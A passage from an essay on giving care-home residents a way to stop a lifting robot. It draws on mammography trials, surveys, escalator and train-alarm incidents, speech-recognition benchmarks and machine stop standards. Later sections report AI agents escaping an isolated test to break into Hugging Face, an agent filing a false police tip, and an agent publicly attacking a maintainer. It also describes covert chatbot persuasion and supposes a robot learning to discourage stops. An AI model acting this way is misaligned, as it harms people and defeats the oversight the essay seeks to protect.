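Other trials support the results on force and image quality better than the result on pain. In Valentina Iotti's Italian trial, *Patient-centred care with self-compression mammography in clinical practice* (2023), 245 women controlled the plate and 250 did not. The women who controlled it used about 12% more force and got images of similar quality, but the median pain score was 4 in both groups. Gaudette, Kilaru and colleagues (2025), in *Patient- vs Technologist-Controlled Mammography Compression*, randomly assigned 382 women and found less pain when the patient had control, with no change in breast thickness from her previous mammogram. In *Impact of patient-controlled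 compression on the mammography experience* (1993), 109 women each compressed one breast and left the other to the technologist, and the breast they compressed themselves hurt less. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported on a comparison that found no significant difference in pain, though 90% of the women found the option useful. Controlling the plate probably reduces pain slightly or not at all, but it doesn't seem to make women stop compression too early.

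At their next mammogram, a year or two later, women in the Italian trial also reported what they remembered of the earlier one. According to Allegretto, when a radiographer had controlled the plate, women who had received stronger compression remembered more discomfort. When the women had controlled it themselves, this association disappeared. Choosing the pressure may have led women to remember less discomfort, or women who tolerate pain well may have chosen to press harder. Self-compression did not increase the return rate, but nearly everyone in both groups returned, so the trial had little chance of detecting an improvement. Self-compression added about a minute to a nine-minute examination.

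These results probably overstate how well a stop control would work for the resident. The women had volunteered, and Henrot and colleagues included only those who could work the control. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, describes radiographers supervising and encouraging the women. The women also knew which group they were in, which can affect how people rate pain. And they could increase the pressure as well as stop it, so we can't tell from the trials whether a control that only stopped it would have worked as well.

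More importantly, the woman and the clinic both want a clear picture, and if she stops too early she may need another one. The earlier calculation about the resident's button was close to the opposite case. The robot did worse by waiting for the resident because her stops had nothing to do with what the operator wanted. A resident who is lifted at seven because the shift starts then has less reason to put up with discomfort, and she might well stop the robot more often.

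Dentists have long used a simpler arrangement, in which they stop drilling when the patient raises a hand. In 1973 the American psychologist Norman Corah reported an experiment in which children who had a button for signalling to the dentist showed less bodily arousal during the most stressful procedures than children without one. An experiment that old is slim evidence, and measuring arousal can't show how often such signals interrupt treatment. A raised hand also works only if the dentist is watching and willing to stop, while the mammography control acts on the plate directly.

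### Older people and the pause button

Researchers in elder care have mostly asked people whether they would want to stop a machine, and have seldom watched them do it. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, surveyed 825 members of an American online research group, whose average age was 64. The respondents considered three technologies that the person who mainly supports them might use: tracking of their driving, sound recording at home to detect changes in brain health, and a video-call robot that that person could steer around their home. They rated five ways of keeping some control.

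The most popular option was being able to pause a technology at home when they wanted privacy, which 94% of respondents rated very or extremely important. The share was 88% for control over when the video robot was on and 67% for having someone check whether they had changed their mind about a technology.

The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because respondents did not have to give up anything, such as quicker help after a fall, to get the pause. Nobody in the sample lived in assisted living, because Berridge and colleagues excluded the two respondents who did. The sample was also 96% white and unusually well educated.

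Comparisons between groups in the survey are more useful. The 201 people who reported memory problems, or had seen a doctor about them, did not differ detectably from the others in how they rated the controls. This is evidence against the assumption that people want less say as their memory fails, although the survey did not test anyone's memory and probably included few people with advanced dementia. Younger respondents cared about the controls even more than older ones. Respondents who'd had a parent with dementia were more likely to consider the controls unimportant. Berridge and colleagues suggest that these respondents had seen how hard it is to provide care with few resources, and so valued the tools more and control over them less.

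They also warn that people's opinions about a technology they have not used may not predict how they will use it. *Domain Experts on Dementia-Care Technologies* (Berridge, Demiris and Kaye, 2021), a two-round survey of 21 specialists in technology for older people, contains a hint about actual use. One specialist recalled earlier work in which older people could pause a device: "They rarely paused it, but being able to was psychologically calming." This is one person's recollection, without numbers or a description of the device. If it is right, a care home can't judge a stop control by how often residents use it, because the control may help them even when they don't use it.

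Older people also seem to care somewhat more about having a stop control than the people who look after them do. Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, introduced the humanoid robot TIAGo to 48 older people attending day care units in Poland and to 53 professional carers, some still students. Each group spent an hour or more with the robot, then rated statements from 1 to 5.

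| Statement | Older people | Carers |
|---|---|---|
| The older person should have control over the robot | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| The older person should be able to switch it off in specific situations, such as friends' visits | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| If its owner switches it off, it should come back on by itself after a while | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The differences are statistically significant but small, and both groups largely agreed with all three statements. The older people were also more enthusiastic about the robot in general, giving higher ratings to its usefulness as a companion and even to its collecting substantial information about them. Their higher scores for control may therefore partly reflect a habit of agreeing. The robot they had encountered offers reminders and games but does not lift people.

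The last row bears on companies' frequent objection that older people, especially those with dementia, might forget to turn a paused device back on. Berridge and colleagues propose a timer, with a signal that the device is about to restart. The older people in Poland apparently shared the worry and liked that kind of solution. A timer makes sense for a robot that reminds people to take their tablets, but a lifting robot that restarted on a timer with someone in the sling would be frightening, so a preference about restarting one machine shouldn't settle the rule for another.

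### The escalator at Davis station

A stop button may achieve little when it depends on bystanders, as a death on an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 shows. Perez recounts from press reports that Steven McCluskey fell at Davis station shortly before 5 a.m. and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed on the adjacent staircase until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

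Two of the riders briefly pulled at him, trying to free him from the running escalator, and then moved on. The button that would have stopped it was close by. So at least some of the riders were willing to help but did not think of the button, or did not think it was theirs to press. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But a man lying still at the foot of an escalator may be harder to interpret than a fight, and early in the morning each rider might have supposed that he was drunk or asleep.

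After McCluskey's death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a woman, and this time somebody used the emergency stop within about two minutes. The improvement is encouraging, but there are only two accidents to compare, and the campaign, news of the death or the presence of more people may explain the difference.

Washington's transit authority originally avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. Both authorities had installed working buttons but began to promote them only after somebody had died. A care home that fits a stop control to its lifting robot could avoid the same mistake fairly easily by letting residents, roommates and staff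 practise with it while the sling is empty.

The accident also shows the limits of giving the control only to bystanders. A man whose shirt is choking him is unlikely to be able to reach a button on the escalator's frame, so his life depended on whether strangers understood what was happening. The roommate might notice a slipped strap or might be asleep, but a resident who can use a control from inside the sling doesn't have to rely on anyone else noticing.

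### Malicious alarms and unanswered ones

Some passengers deliberately misuse emergency alarms. Greater Anglia, which runs trains in the east of England, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, or about four a week. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of nearly 19 minutes each. The company carries tens of millions of passengers a year, so very few of them misuse the alarm, but each one who does can delay several hundred others. A count of genuine alarms would make the figure more useful, because it would show how likely an alarm is to be malicious when a driver hears one.

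British railways have tried to deter misuse with penalties. In 1933 the alarm handle carried a warning of a £5 fine for improper use, and pulling an alarm without reasonable cause is still an offence. A fine may discourage a bored teenager, but a penalty for misusing the resident's own control would do harm, because it would deter people who already worry about being a nuisance. The resident also has much less opportunity for mischief than a train passenger, since a needless stop mainly delays her own breakfast. The railway figures are a better guide to what might happen if visitors could stop the robot than to what residents would do.

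Misuse can also be hard to trace. When an escalator stops abruptly and a rider falls, anyone nearby could have pressed the stop button. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), Maryland's highest court refused to infer from such a stop that the store had been negligent. A lifting robot could easily record which control someone used and when, but the record would also let a manager see which residents stop the robot most often.

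In August 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a train carriage with smoke at Holland Park, a London Underground station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw nothing happen and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out at the ends of the carriages and onto the track. The official investigators found that fear had spread because the passengers "perceived little or no response" and could see no staff.

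Perez argues that the alarm had worked as designed. But nobody had told the passengers that anyone had received it. Much the same thing happened on a much larger scale at Clapham Common in May 2023, when a train stopped with two of its six cars still in the tunnel and about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out. The investigators thought a possible underlying factor was that the Underground had not applied what it should have learned from Holland Park.

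The misunderstanding comes from how passenger alarms developed. The first British rule, from 1868, gave passengers a way to communicate with the crew, not to stop the train. On modern trains, an alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This is sensible because a fire is more dangerous in a tunnel. But a passenger who pulls a red handle reasonably expects the train to stop, and if it keeps moving without explanation, she may conclude that the alarm is broken.

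Suppose a resident being lifted in a sling says "stop" and the robot, correctly, begins lowering her to the mattress. Because the motors are still running, she could easily think the robot has not registered her command, and she may try to wriggle free half a metre above the bed. A spoken reply within a second or so would be a simple way to prevent that. Freezing in silence might be almost as bad, because she would not know whether anyone was coming.

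### Machines that learn from being stopped

An escalator stops the same way whoever presses the button, and it runs the same way the next morning. A mammography plate does not adjust to women who tend to stop it early. None of these machines has a model of the person holding the control, so if people use it less often, the cause is the people, the staff or a change an engineer made.

An AI system could change how often people stop it. Suppose a lifting robot learns from experience and scores a point for each lift it finishes. It may learn that the resident says "stop" less often when it lifts her slowly, which is what the home would want. It may also learn that she says it less often when it starts before she is fully awake, or when it first tells her that stopping will make her late for breakfast. The home's records would show fewer stops in all three cases. The specialist's remark about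 the rarely used pause is reassuring partly because the device presumably couldn't discourage people from using it. If a robot that learns were rarely stopped, that would be much weaker evidence that residents were content.

A home could partly deal with this by collecting evidence the robot cannot influence. Staff could record bruises, ask residents about their lifts when the robot is out of the room, and count how often residents refuse a lift before it begins. If stops fell while refusals rose, residents would probably have learned that avoiding the robot is easier than stopping it.

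The mammography and pause-button evidence is also limited because stopping carries little risk in either case. When the plate releases, the woman is standing safely on the floor, and when someone pauses a camera, it stops recording. People have mostly had good experiences with stop controls of this kind. Trains and escalators are closer to the lift, because stopping them can injure someone or leave people stuck in a tunnel, and their record is more mixed. The encouraging results therefore apply best to the first moments of a lift, while the sling is still slack. Once the resident is in the air, she can say "stop" at a sensible time and still be hurt if the robot halts badly.

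## Giving the signal and having it recognised

For a resident to stop a lifting robot, she has to know that it is acting on her and be able to give a signal, and the robot has to detect the signal and interpret it correctly. If each of these four steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 81% of the time. She also needs confirmation that the signal was recognised, or she may not know whether to keep trying.

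### Noticing that a system is at work

The resident will almost certainly notice a machine lifting them out of bed, but people often don't know that software is acting on them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a case in which the operator deliberately hid the software's influence. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

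The targets of the secret persuasion barely noticed it. On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot only about 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them than users of the ordinary version did. They trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages. They were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a few may have felt vaguely uneasy, but people can't tell from vague unease what they need to stop. They knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, so ordinary users would probably notice even less.

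The secret persuasion hardly worked, either. It moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Four in ten of the targets never encountered an argument. If a chatbot's argument is too subtle to notice, it may not persuade anyone. But an algorithm that cuts someone's care hours affects her whether or not she knows what caused the cut.

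A stop button would have been useless to most of these people. When the people affected can't notice an action, someone else has to watch for it or the operator has to tell them. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot starts giving different, more political answers to the same prompts.

Physical machines can also go unnoticed, for example when a robot approaches the bed while the resident is dozing. *Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026) argues that household robots should demand as little attention as possible. That suits a robot putting away laundry, but one about to lift someone should get her attention first. The paper also suggests that robots show where they are heading with lights or a path projected on the floor, which would help the courier in the corridor. The resident's robot could announce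 the lift and wait a few seconds, because stopping is easiest before the sling tightens.

### Signals she can give

Robots usually have an emergency button, but it may be placed to suit someone standing beside the machine. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya note that the humanoid robot Pepper has its button on its back, just below the neck, and that TIAGo has one on its base. If a lifting robot had its button in either place, the person in the sling probably couldn't reach it.

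No study seems to have compared the alternatives on a lifting robot, so the following table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Signal | Speed | Who may be unable to use it | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button or squeeze bulb | Almost immediate if it is already in her hand | People with a weak grip, or who forget it is there | She drops it, or leans on it |
| Spoken word | About a second | People with little or no speech | Noise hides it, or the television says it |
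| Gesture | About a second | People with paralysis or severe tremor | The sling blocks the camera, or she was only waving |
| Gaze | Up to a second of steady looking | People with poor sight or little head control | She looks at the target without meaning to choose it |
| Switch worked by head or breath | Almost immediate | People for whom nobody has fitted one | A cough or spasm sets it off |
| Pulling away | Almost immediate, with no need to remember a command | People who are very weak or sedated | A spasm looks like an objection |

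A patient in an MRI scanner usually holds a similar rubber squeeze bulb to call the operator. It works in the dark and in loud noise, and she doesn't have to find it first.

Another option is to reverse the signal, so that the machine moves only while the person keeps giving it. People who work close to an industrial robot often hold a grip switch that lets the arm move only while they keep it half pressed. If they let go or clench their hand, the arm stops. A lifting robot could similarly move only while the resident squeezed a handle. Unlike a robot with an ordinary stop button, it would stop if she fainted or forgot the word "stop". But someone with arthritis might be unable to keep squeezing for the whole lift, and each time she let go, she would be left waiting in mid-air.

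Offering two signals reduces missed stops but adds false ones. Suppose a robot's speech recognition misses 20% of a resident's attempts to stop a lift, and a squeeze bulb misses 10%. If she uses both and they fail independently, the robot misses 2%. But if the two signals wrongly halt 3% and 2% of lifts, offering both wrongly halts nearly 5%. In practice the misses won't be fully independent, because a resident who is about to faint may lose her voice and her grip together.

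### Recognising impaired speech

Many people who need lifting prefer to use their voice, as did most of the disabled people in the Norwegian focus groups. But strokes, Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy often cause dysarthria, in which poor control of the speech muscles makes words slurred, slow or faint. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight speakers. The services got about 1% to 8% of the words wrong when dysarthria was mild and 52% to 69% wrong when it was severe.

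Newer systems transcribe dysarthric speech fairly well on average. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) used 11,218 recordings from a much larger collection. The best of 25 off-the-shelf systems got 13.4% of words wrong. Training another model on dysarthric speech cut its error rate from 13.9% to 6.6%, even for speakers who were not in its training data. Giving the speaker's diagnosis to models without this training did not help and often made the transcripts worse.

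Average error rates understate how often speech recognition fails for people with the most severe speech impairments. Moure and colleagues found that errors rose sharply with severity. The best new system in *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) misrecognised about 19% of single words overall, but 51% for the least intelligible speakers. A home that chose a voice-controlled robot for its average error rate could leave some residents with a spoken stop command that fails about half the time.

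A stop control has an easier task than these systems because it needs to recognise only one word, not transcribe whatever someone says. Alsayegh and Masood left out utterances of one or two words, including "stop", so their results don't show how well the services would recognise it. A system that listens for a few fixed words and has samples of the speaker's voice can do far better. *Optimizing Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that won a competition to recognise ten Mandarin wake words (words that activate a device) spoken by people with dysarthria. The system missed 0.5% of the wake words and mistook 0.3% of other recordings for one.

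Those are excellent results, but they come from easy conditions. According to *PB-LRDWWS System for the SLT 2024 Low-Resource Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting Challenge* (2024), the organisers made the recordings without background noise and did not test systems on a continuous stream of sound. Even with a 0.3% false alarm rate, a system in a care home would needlessly halt about one lift in eleven if people in the room said thirty things during each lift.

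Designers can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. In an earlier test by Liu and colleagues, a strict setting missed 6.75% of the wake words and gave false alarms on 0.22% of other recordings. A looser setting missed only 2.75% but gave false alarms on 0.47%. The competition weighted the two error rates equally, which makes sense for switching on a speaker. The looser setting is better for a stop control, because a miss can lead to an injury, while a false alarm early in the lift wastes perhaps a minute.

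Makers of voice assistants have reason to prefer missed requests to accidental activations, because customers dislike devices that respond when no one has addressed them. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) describes a filter that prioritises suppressing accidental activations. On difficult cases that an existing system had got wrong, the filter rejected about 30% of genuine requests. If a manufacturer reused this kind of assistant in a lifting robot, the robot would be tuned to risk missing a stop command rather than stop by accident.

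Requiring a wake word before "stop" would add another way for the command to fail. In shared rooms, the system also has to work out whether the same person said both. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) reports that one method attributed the wake word and the command to different speakers in 24% of the utterances it should have accepted. Having the robot respond to "stop" alone would be safer.

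Dementia affects the voice as well as memory. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that people with dementia read scripted commands aloud more slowly and quietly than other participants. A larger speech model made fewer errors for everyone and helped people with dementia most. But the participants were reading from a script, while a frightened resident has to find the word herself. She might say "ow" or "no", or go back to the language she spoke as a child. The robot should recognise whatever words she uses to mean "stop".

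Human listeners aren't necessarily more reliable than speech recognition. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a system built for one Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. On 25 short recordings, the system had a character error rate of 57%, while four of the speaker's own assistants averaged 71%, and it did better than three of them. Strangers had error rates over 100%, which is possible because added letters count as errors. The assistants could not see the speaker's face, and one speaker is a very small sample. Still, the result weakens the case for relaying a resident's "stop" through a care worker, particularly a temporary one who has just met her.

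Even a perfect transcription would leave some doubt about what she meant. She might be telling her roommate to stop humming, or saying "don't stop" because she wants the lift over with. Like the doctor in the Canadian brain-scan case, the robot would have to ask, which has little downside while the sling is still slack.

### Knowing that the signal has arrived

Even people who hold a dedicated emergency button want to know that it has worked. During a research project with robot arms, a woman whose job was to press the button if necessary did so and immediately worried that she hadn't "pressed it properly", although the robot had frozen with a loud clunk. In *Somatic Safety*, Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) took this as a sign that people need to practise with the button.

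The resident also needs a reply, but a spoken one would not help her if she is deaf or has taken out her hearing aids. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya recommend combining sound, light and vibration for important alerts, and that would work here too. The reply would also help with false stops, since a resident who learns that the robot has misheard her can tell it to carry on.

### Someone else's hand on the button

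*Somatic Safety* is also a rare account of people letting robots touch them while somebody else controlled the emergency stop. Over more than a year of workshops, professional dancers, some of whom used prostheses, improvised with a pair of robot arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand, and the second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Two team members each watched one of the arms, ready to press a red emergency button.

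In one session, a dancer turned away from the robot arm and ducked beneath it, and the arm lightly touched the dancer's back. The button holder tensed and kept her hand over the button but did not press it. She felt uncomfortable and asked herself, "should I make the decision to shut it down?" She decided to trust the dancer, who later described a moment in that dance as one of the nicest they'd had with the robot.

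On another occasion, the team played a recording on the wrong arm by mistake. A dancer was leaning back on cushions, with prostheses removed, when the arm began to move. The dancer drew both arms in and glanced at the button holder. About nine seconds later, with the arm close to the dancer's thigh, the holder pressed the button. Most of the delay came before the arm swung towards the dancer's legs, so the holder was not especially slow. The soft cushions, which the team had added for safety, may have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

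The arrangement left the dancers' hands free and let them concentrate fully, while the holder could see parts of the robot that they couldn't. The dancers could also take risks, because the holder knew how they danced. Passers-by would be a poor substitute for the holder. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) left a delivery robot apparently stuck on the streets. Most people walked past without paying it much attention, and adding a waving flagpole made little difference. That robot was harmless and deliberately unobtrusive, but the result suggests that someone has to be given the job of watching.

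The arrangement gave the dancer on the cushions no direct control. They could presumably have shouted, but without a button they depended on the holder to interpret a glance, and the holder worried about spoiling a good dance. As one participant put it, the people involved "will all necessarily have different stopping points". Benford and colleagues discussed whether an expert in robots or an expert in dance should hold the button, but the person beside the robot is a third candidate. A care home should also have a watcher, whom it would have to pay, but the resident should still have their own control.

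### Flinching as an objection

Some residents cannot use any signal that requires a decision. The law in England and Wales already has a rule for people who object without being able to explain themselves. Section 33 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers research on people who lack the capacity to consent. Researchers may not do anything to which such a person appears to object, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise", unless they are trying to protect her from harm or to prevent or reduce pain or discomfort. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the project, they must withdraw her without delay. They may continue a treatment only if they reasonably believe that stopping it would put her health at significant risk.

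Under this rule, pulling an arm away counts, and she doesn't need to understand the research or give a reason. But a lift, unlike most research, is meant to benefit her, and the Act gives carers more freedom. They may act in her best interests after considering her wishes and feelings.

Even so, resistance changes what carers may do. Under section 6 of the Act, using force to do something a person resists is restraint. Carers may restrain her only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to how likely and serious that harm is. A home whose robot keeps lifting a woman while she pulls away from the sling is arguably restraining her. Preventing a late breakfast would hardly justify that, but getting her out of wet bedding when she has broken skin might. If the robot can't detect resistance and nobody is watching, the home's staff can't know that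 they need a justification.

There is therefore a good case for treating an apparent objection as a signal to stop, at least provisionally. The harm this does depends on how often the robot mistakes ordinary movement for an objection. Suppose residents physically object in 20 of every 1,000 lifts. A detector catches 18 of those objections (90%) but also halts 49 of the other 980 lifts (5%), so there are nearly three false alarms for every objection it catches. The detector is still worthwhile if halting for a real objection does at least 2.7 times as much good as a needless halt does harm.

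With the sling slack, it easily passes that test, because a needless halt wastes half a minute and a real objection may mean that something hurts. Once she is in the air, a sudden halt might frighten her more than the lift did, so the robot might do better to slow down and ask before it stops. Benford and colleagues suggest something similar after watching dancers repeatedly trigger an automatic freeze by moving the robot arms too fast or too far. The freeze gave no warning and ended the dance each time, and they would have preferred an arm that began to resist as it approached its limits.

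Tuning the robot to an average rate of false alarms would also be unfair to some residents. A woman with cerebral palsy may have a spasm whenever the sling tightens, and a robot that treated every spasm as an objection might never get her out of bed. Someone with advanced Parkinson's disease may be in pain and hardly move. The robot would need a record of how each resident normally moves and shows distress, written with people who know her well. Some British care services already keep short documents of this kind, called communication passports. Staff would still have to check on residents who show very little, because a resident who stays still has not necessarily consented.

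Too many false alarms can also wear out the people who respond to them. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya mention "alarm fatigue" in hospitals, where staff who hear alarms all day start to ignore them. If every flinch summoned a care worker, the worker would soon stop hurrying. A robot could instead pause and ask the resident first, then call a worker only if she did not settle or gave no clear answer.

### Software agents with unknown operators

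A person in a sling knows which machine to stop, but people affected by software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) may see only a message or a form. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police about this on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

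During the 81 days in between, the police could have discarded the tip, but they had no obvious way to find out who had sent it or ask the sender to stop. The murder victim's family was in an even weaker position, because a false lead could affect them even if they never saw the form.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped agents whose operator it could not identify. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were in an internal security test in July 2026 that was supposed to keep them isolated. They found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out, and four days later OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

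So a target doesn't always need to know who the operator is. Hugging Face controlled the systems under attack and had a security team to defend them. But it could only stop what the agents were doing to it, not what they might do to anyone else.

An individual seldom has even that much protection. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change proposed by an AI agent. By his account, the agent then published a post attacking him by name and accusing him of gatekeeping. His authority over the project let him close the code request, but he had no control over the website where the post appeared and didn't know who was running the agent.

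Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier, and people who dealt with it could look up information about it. They proposed this partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues described further tools, including ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person or company, separate channels for agents' traffic, systems for reporting incidents, and ways to undo an agent's actions.

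If the murder tip had carried an identifier, the police could have learned on the first day that an AI had sent it, and their website might have rejected it automatically. Shambaugh could have contacted whoever was responsible for the agent. The operator's name need not be public, as long as someone can pass on an urgent message. A car's number plate, similarly, doesn't show its owner's address. Identifiers would probably have helped Hugging Face less, because agents that had escaped their test environment might not have kept theirs.

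People who run malicious agents would also leave identifiers off or forge them. Bulk email is a partly encouraging precedent. Since 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required large senders of marketing email to include a machine-readable one-click unsubscribe option and to honour requests within two days. The recipient doesn't need to know who the sender is. Senders have a reason to comply because the mail companies can block them if they don't. Websites and code-hosting services could similarly refuse agents that carry no identifier, though some agents would still get through, as fraudulent email does.

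A contact address alone would only let Shambaugh complain. To let him stop the agent, the operator would have to connect that address to it, so that a valid request halted whatever the agent was doing to him, perhaps while it continued its other work. Somebody would also have to check that the request came from him, not a rival posing as him. He would need a reply confirming that the agent had stopped, since an agent that goes quiet may only be preparing its next post. Stopping the agent would not take down the post it had already published, so he would still need the operator or the website to correct it.

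## Halting safely and deciding who may restart

A lifting robot that has recognised "stop" still needs a safe way to stop. Cutting the power, which is usually right for a circular saw, could drop a resident held half a metre above her mattress, or leave her hanging from a machine that can no longer lower her.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, summarise the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

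- **Category 0** removes power immediately, without controlling how the machine comes to rest.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and keeps the power on.

An emergency stop should normally be category 0 or 1. The standard allows an exception where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the machine checks that it is standing still. A lifting robot might qualify, since Gao and colleagues note that removing power can release a load.

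A second standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop, which supplements guards and other protection but can't replace them. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must override all the machine's other functions. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets it, and the reset must not restart it.

Under the override rule, if a care worker hits the red button while the robot is lowering the resident, the emergency stop may cancel the lowering and leave her in the air. So her own stop should probably be a separate control that halts the lift and puts her down. The red button would be for a machine that is out of control, such as one whose motor keeps pulling when it should have stopped.

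### From "stop" to the mattress

Suppose she says "stop" while directly above the bed. A good halt has six steps, and at least one of them can go wrong in each category.

| Step | What the robot does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Slows the arm smoothly to a halt | Category 0 cuts power while the arm is moving, so she may jolt or swing |
| Hold | Keeps her weight steady | Category 0 drops her if only the motors were holding her |
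| Ask | Offers to put her down, and picks the nearest suitable support if she doesn't answer | No category covers this step |
| Lower | Sets her down slowly | Categories 0 and 1 may already have cut the power it needs |
| Release | Slackens the sling once the mattress carries her | Category 2 leaves the arm powered while someone unhooks her |
| Call staff | Brings a care worker to check on her | No category covers this step |

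The categories describe what happens to the power but don't specify where the person ends up. In a category 1 stop, the robot may put the resident down before switching itself off, or it may switch off with her still in mid-air, depending on whether the designer treats lowering her as part of the controlled stop. A care home choosing a robot should therefore ask where the resident will be when the power goes off.

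The robot also needs a brake that holds her without power. Perez describes an oil train that an engineer parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, on 5 July 2013. Too few hand brakes were set to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

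The nearest support isn't always the best. If the resident has fainted, she should lie flat on the bed even if the chair is closer. The robot should alert staff as soon as it freezes, even though calling them comes last in the table, because a care worker may take several minutes to arrive.

The robot has to prepare for all this before it lifts her. Carey and Everitt's caution condition would require an acceptable way to put her down at every moment of the lift. Parking the chair right beside the bed comes close to meeting that condition, because she is then hardly ever above bare floor.

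### Robots that fall and treatments that can't simply end

Unlike a lifting frame on a wide base, a walking robot falls over without power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens test cell in which a small humanoid moves cubes between two workstations. If someone presses the emergency button or crosses a light beam, a safety controller orders the robot to stop. Established methods can certify this kind of equipment up to the point where the controller sends the order.

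In an ordinary Siemens emergency stop, a pair of switches cuts the power as the last step. The humanoid can't stop this way, because its safe state is a balanced standstill, which requires its motors and balancing software to keep working. Ding and colleagues say there is not yet a certified way to carry out the last step for the humanoid.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes restricting what the robot does before a stop is needed. The robot should stay in states from which a backup controller can reliably bring it to a stable stance, and a trained monitor estimates whether it is still in such a state. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a way to decide when an upright stop is no longer realistic. Forcing an upright stop during a fast run can be worse than a controlled fall, so the system switches to falling.

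In simulation, this system stopped the robot successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting points and failed from about one in 28. The starting movements differed from those in its training, so a slow, well-rehearsed lift might succeed more often. But any fall is unacceptable when the robot is carrying a person, so for now a wheeled frame seems a much better choice for moving residents.

Some medical treatments also cannot be switched off safely. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, technology developers and regulators about an AI-controlled infusion pump for intensive care. The main example was a pump that adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin, but one nurse imagined a pump failing to deliver noradrenaline, a drug that keeps blood pressure up, and the patient's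 heart stopping. The nurse was concerned about who would be accountable, and the study did not examine stop controls. But a stop command that switched off the noradrenaline could do the same harm.

With a pump like this, "stop" could mean that the AI should no longer adjust the dose or that the drug should no longer flow. If only the AI stops, the pump still needs a rate. Keeping noradrenaline at its last rate for a few minutes may be fairly safe, but doing the same with insulin could push blood sugar dangerously low. Patients in intensive care can receive six to twelve infusions at once, so designers would have to choose a safe state for each drug. A patient still has the right to refuse the drug itself, but a clinician may have to reduce it gradually.

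### When "making it safe" means finishing the job

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a proposal for supervising robots after certification, separate two actions that are easy to confuse. Someone may withdraw a robot's authority to operate, or may physically stop it. If a robot loses its authority while it is moving a patient from bed to wheelchair, halting on the spot may cause the harm that the supervision was meant to prevent. They propose six graded responses:

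1. Switch to a restricted fallback mode.
2. Reduce speed and autonomy.
3. Continue only as far as a safe intermediate state, such as returning the patient to a supported position.
4. Ask a qualified person to take over.
5. Make a controlled stop if nobody does so in time.
6. Cut the power at once if a breach of a basic safety limit, such as the limit on force, requires it.

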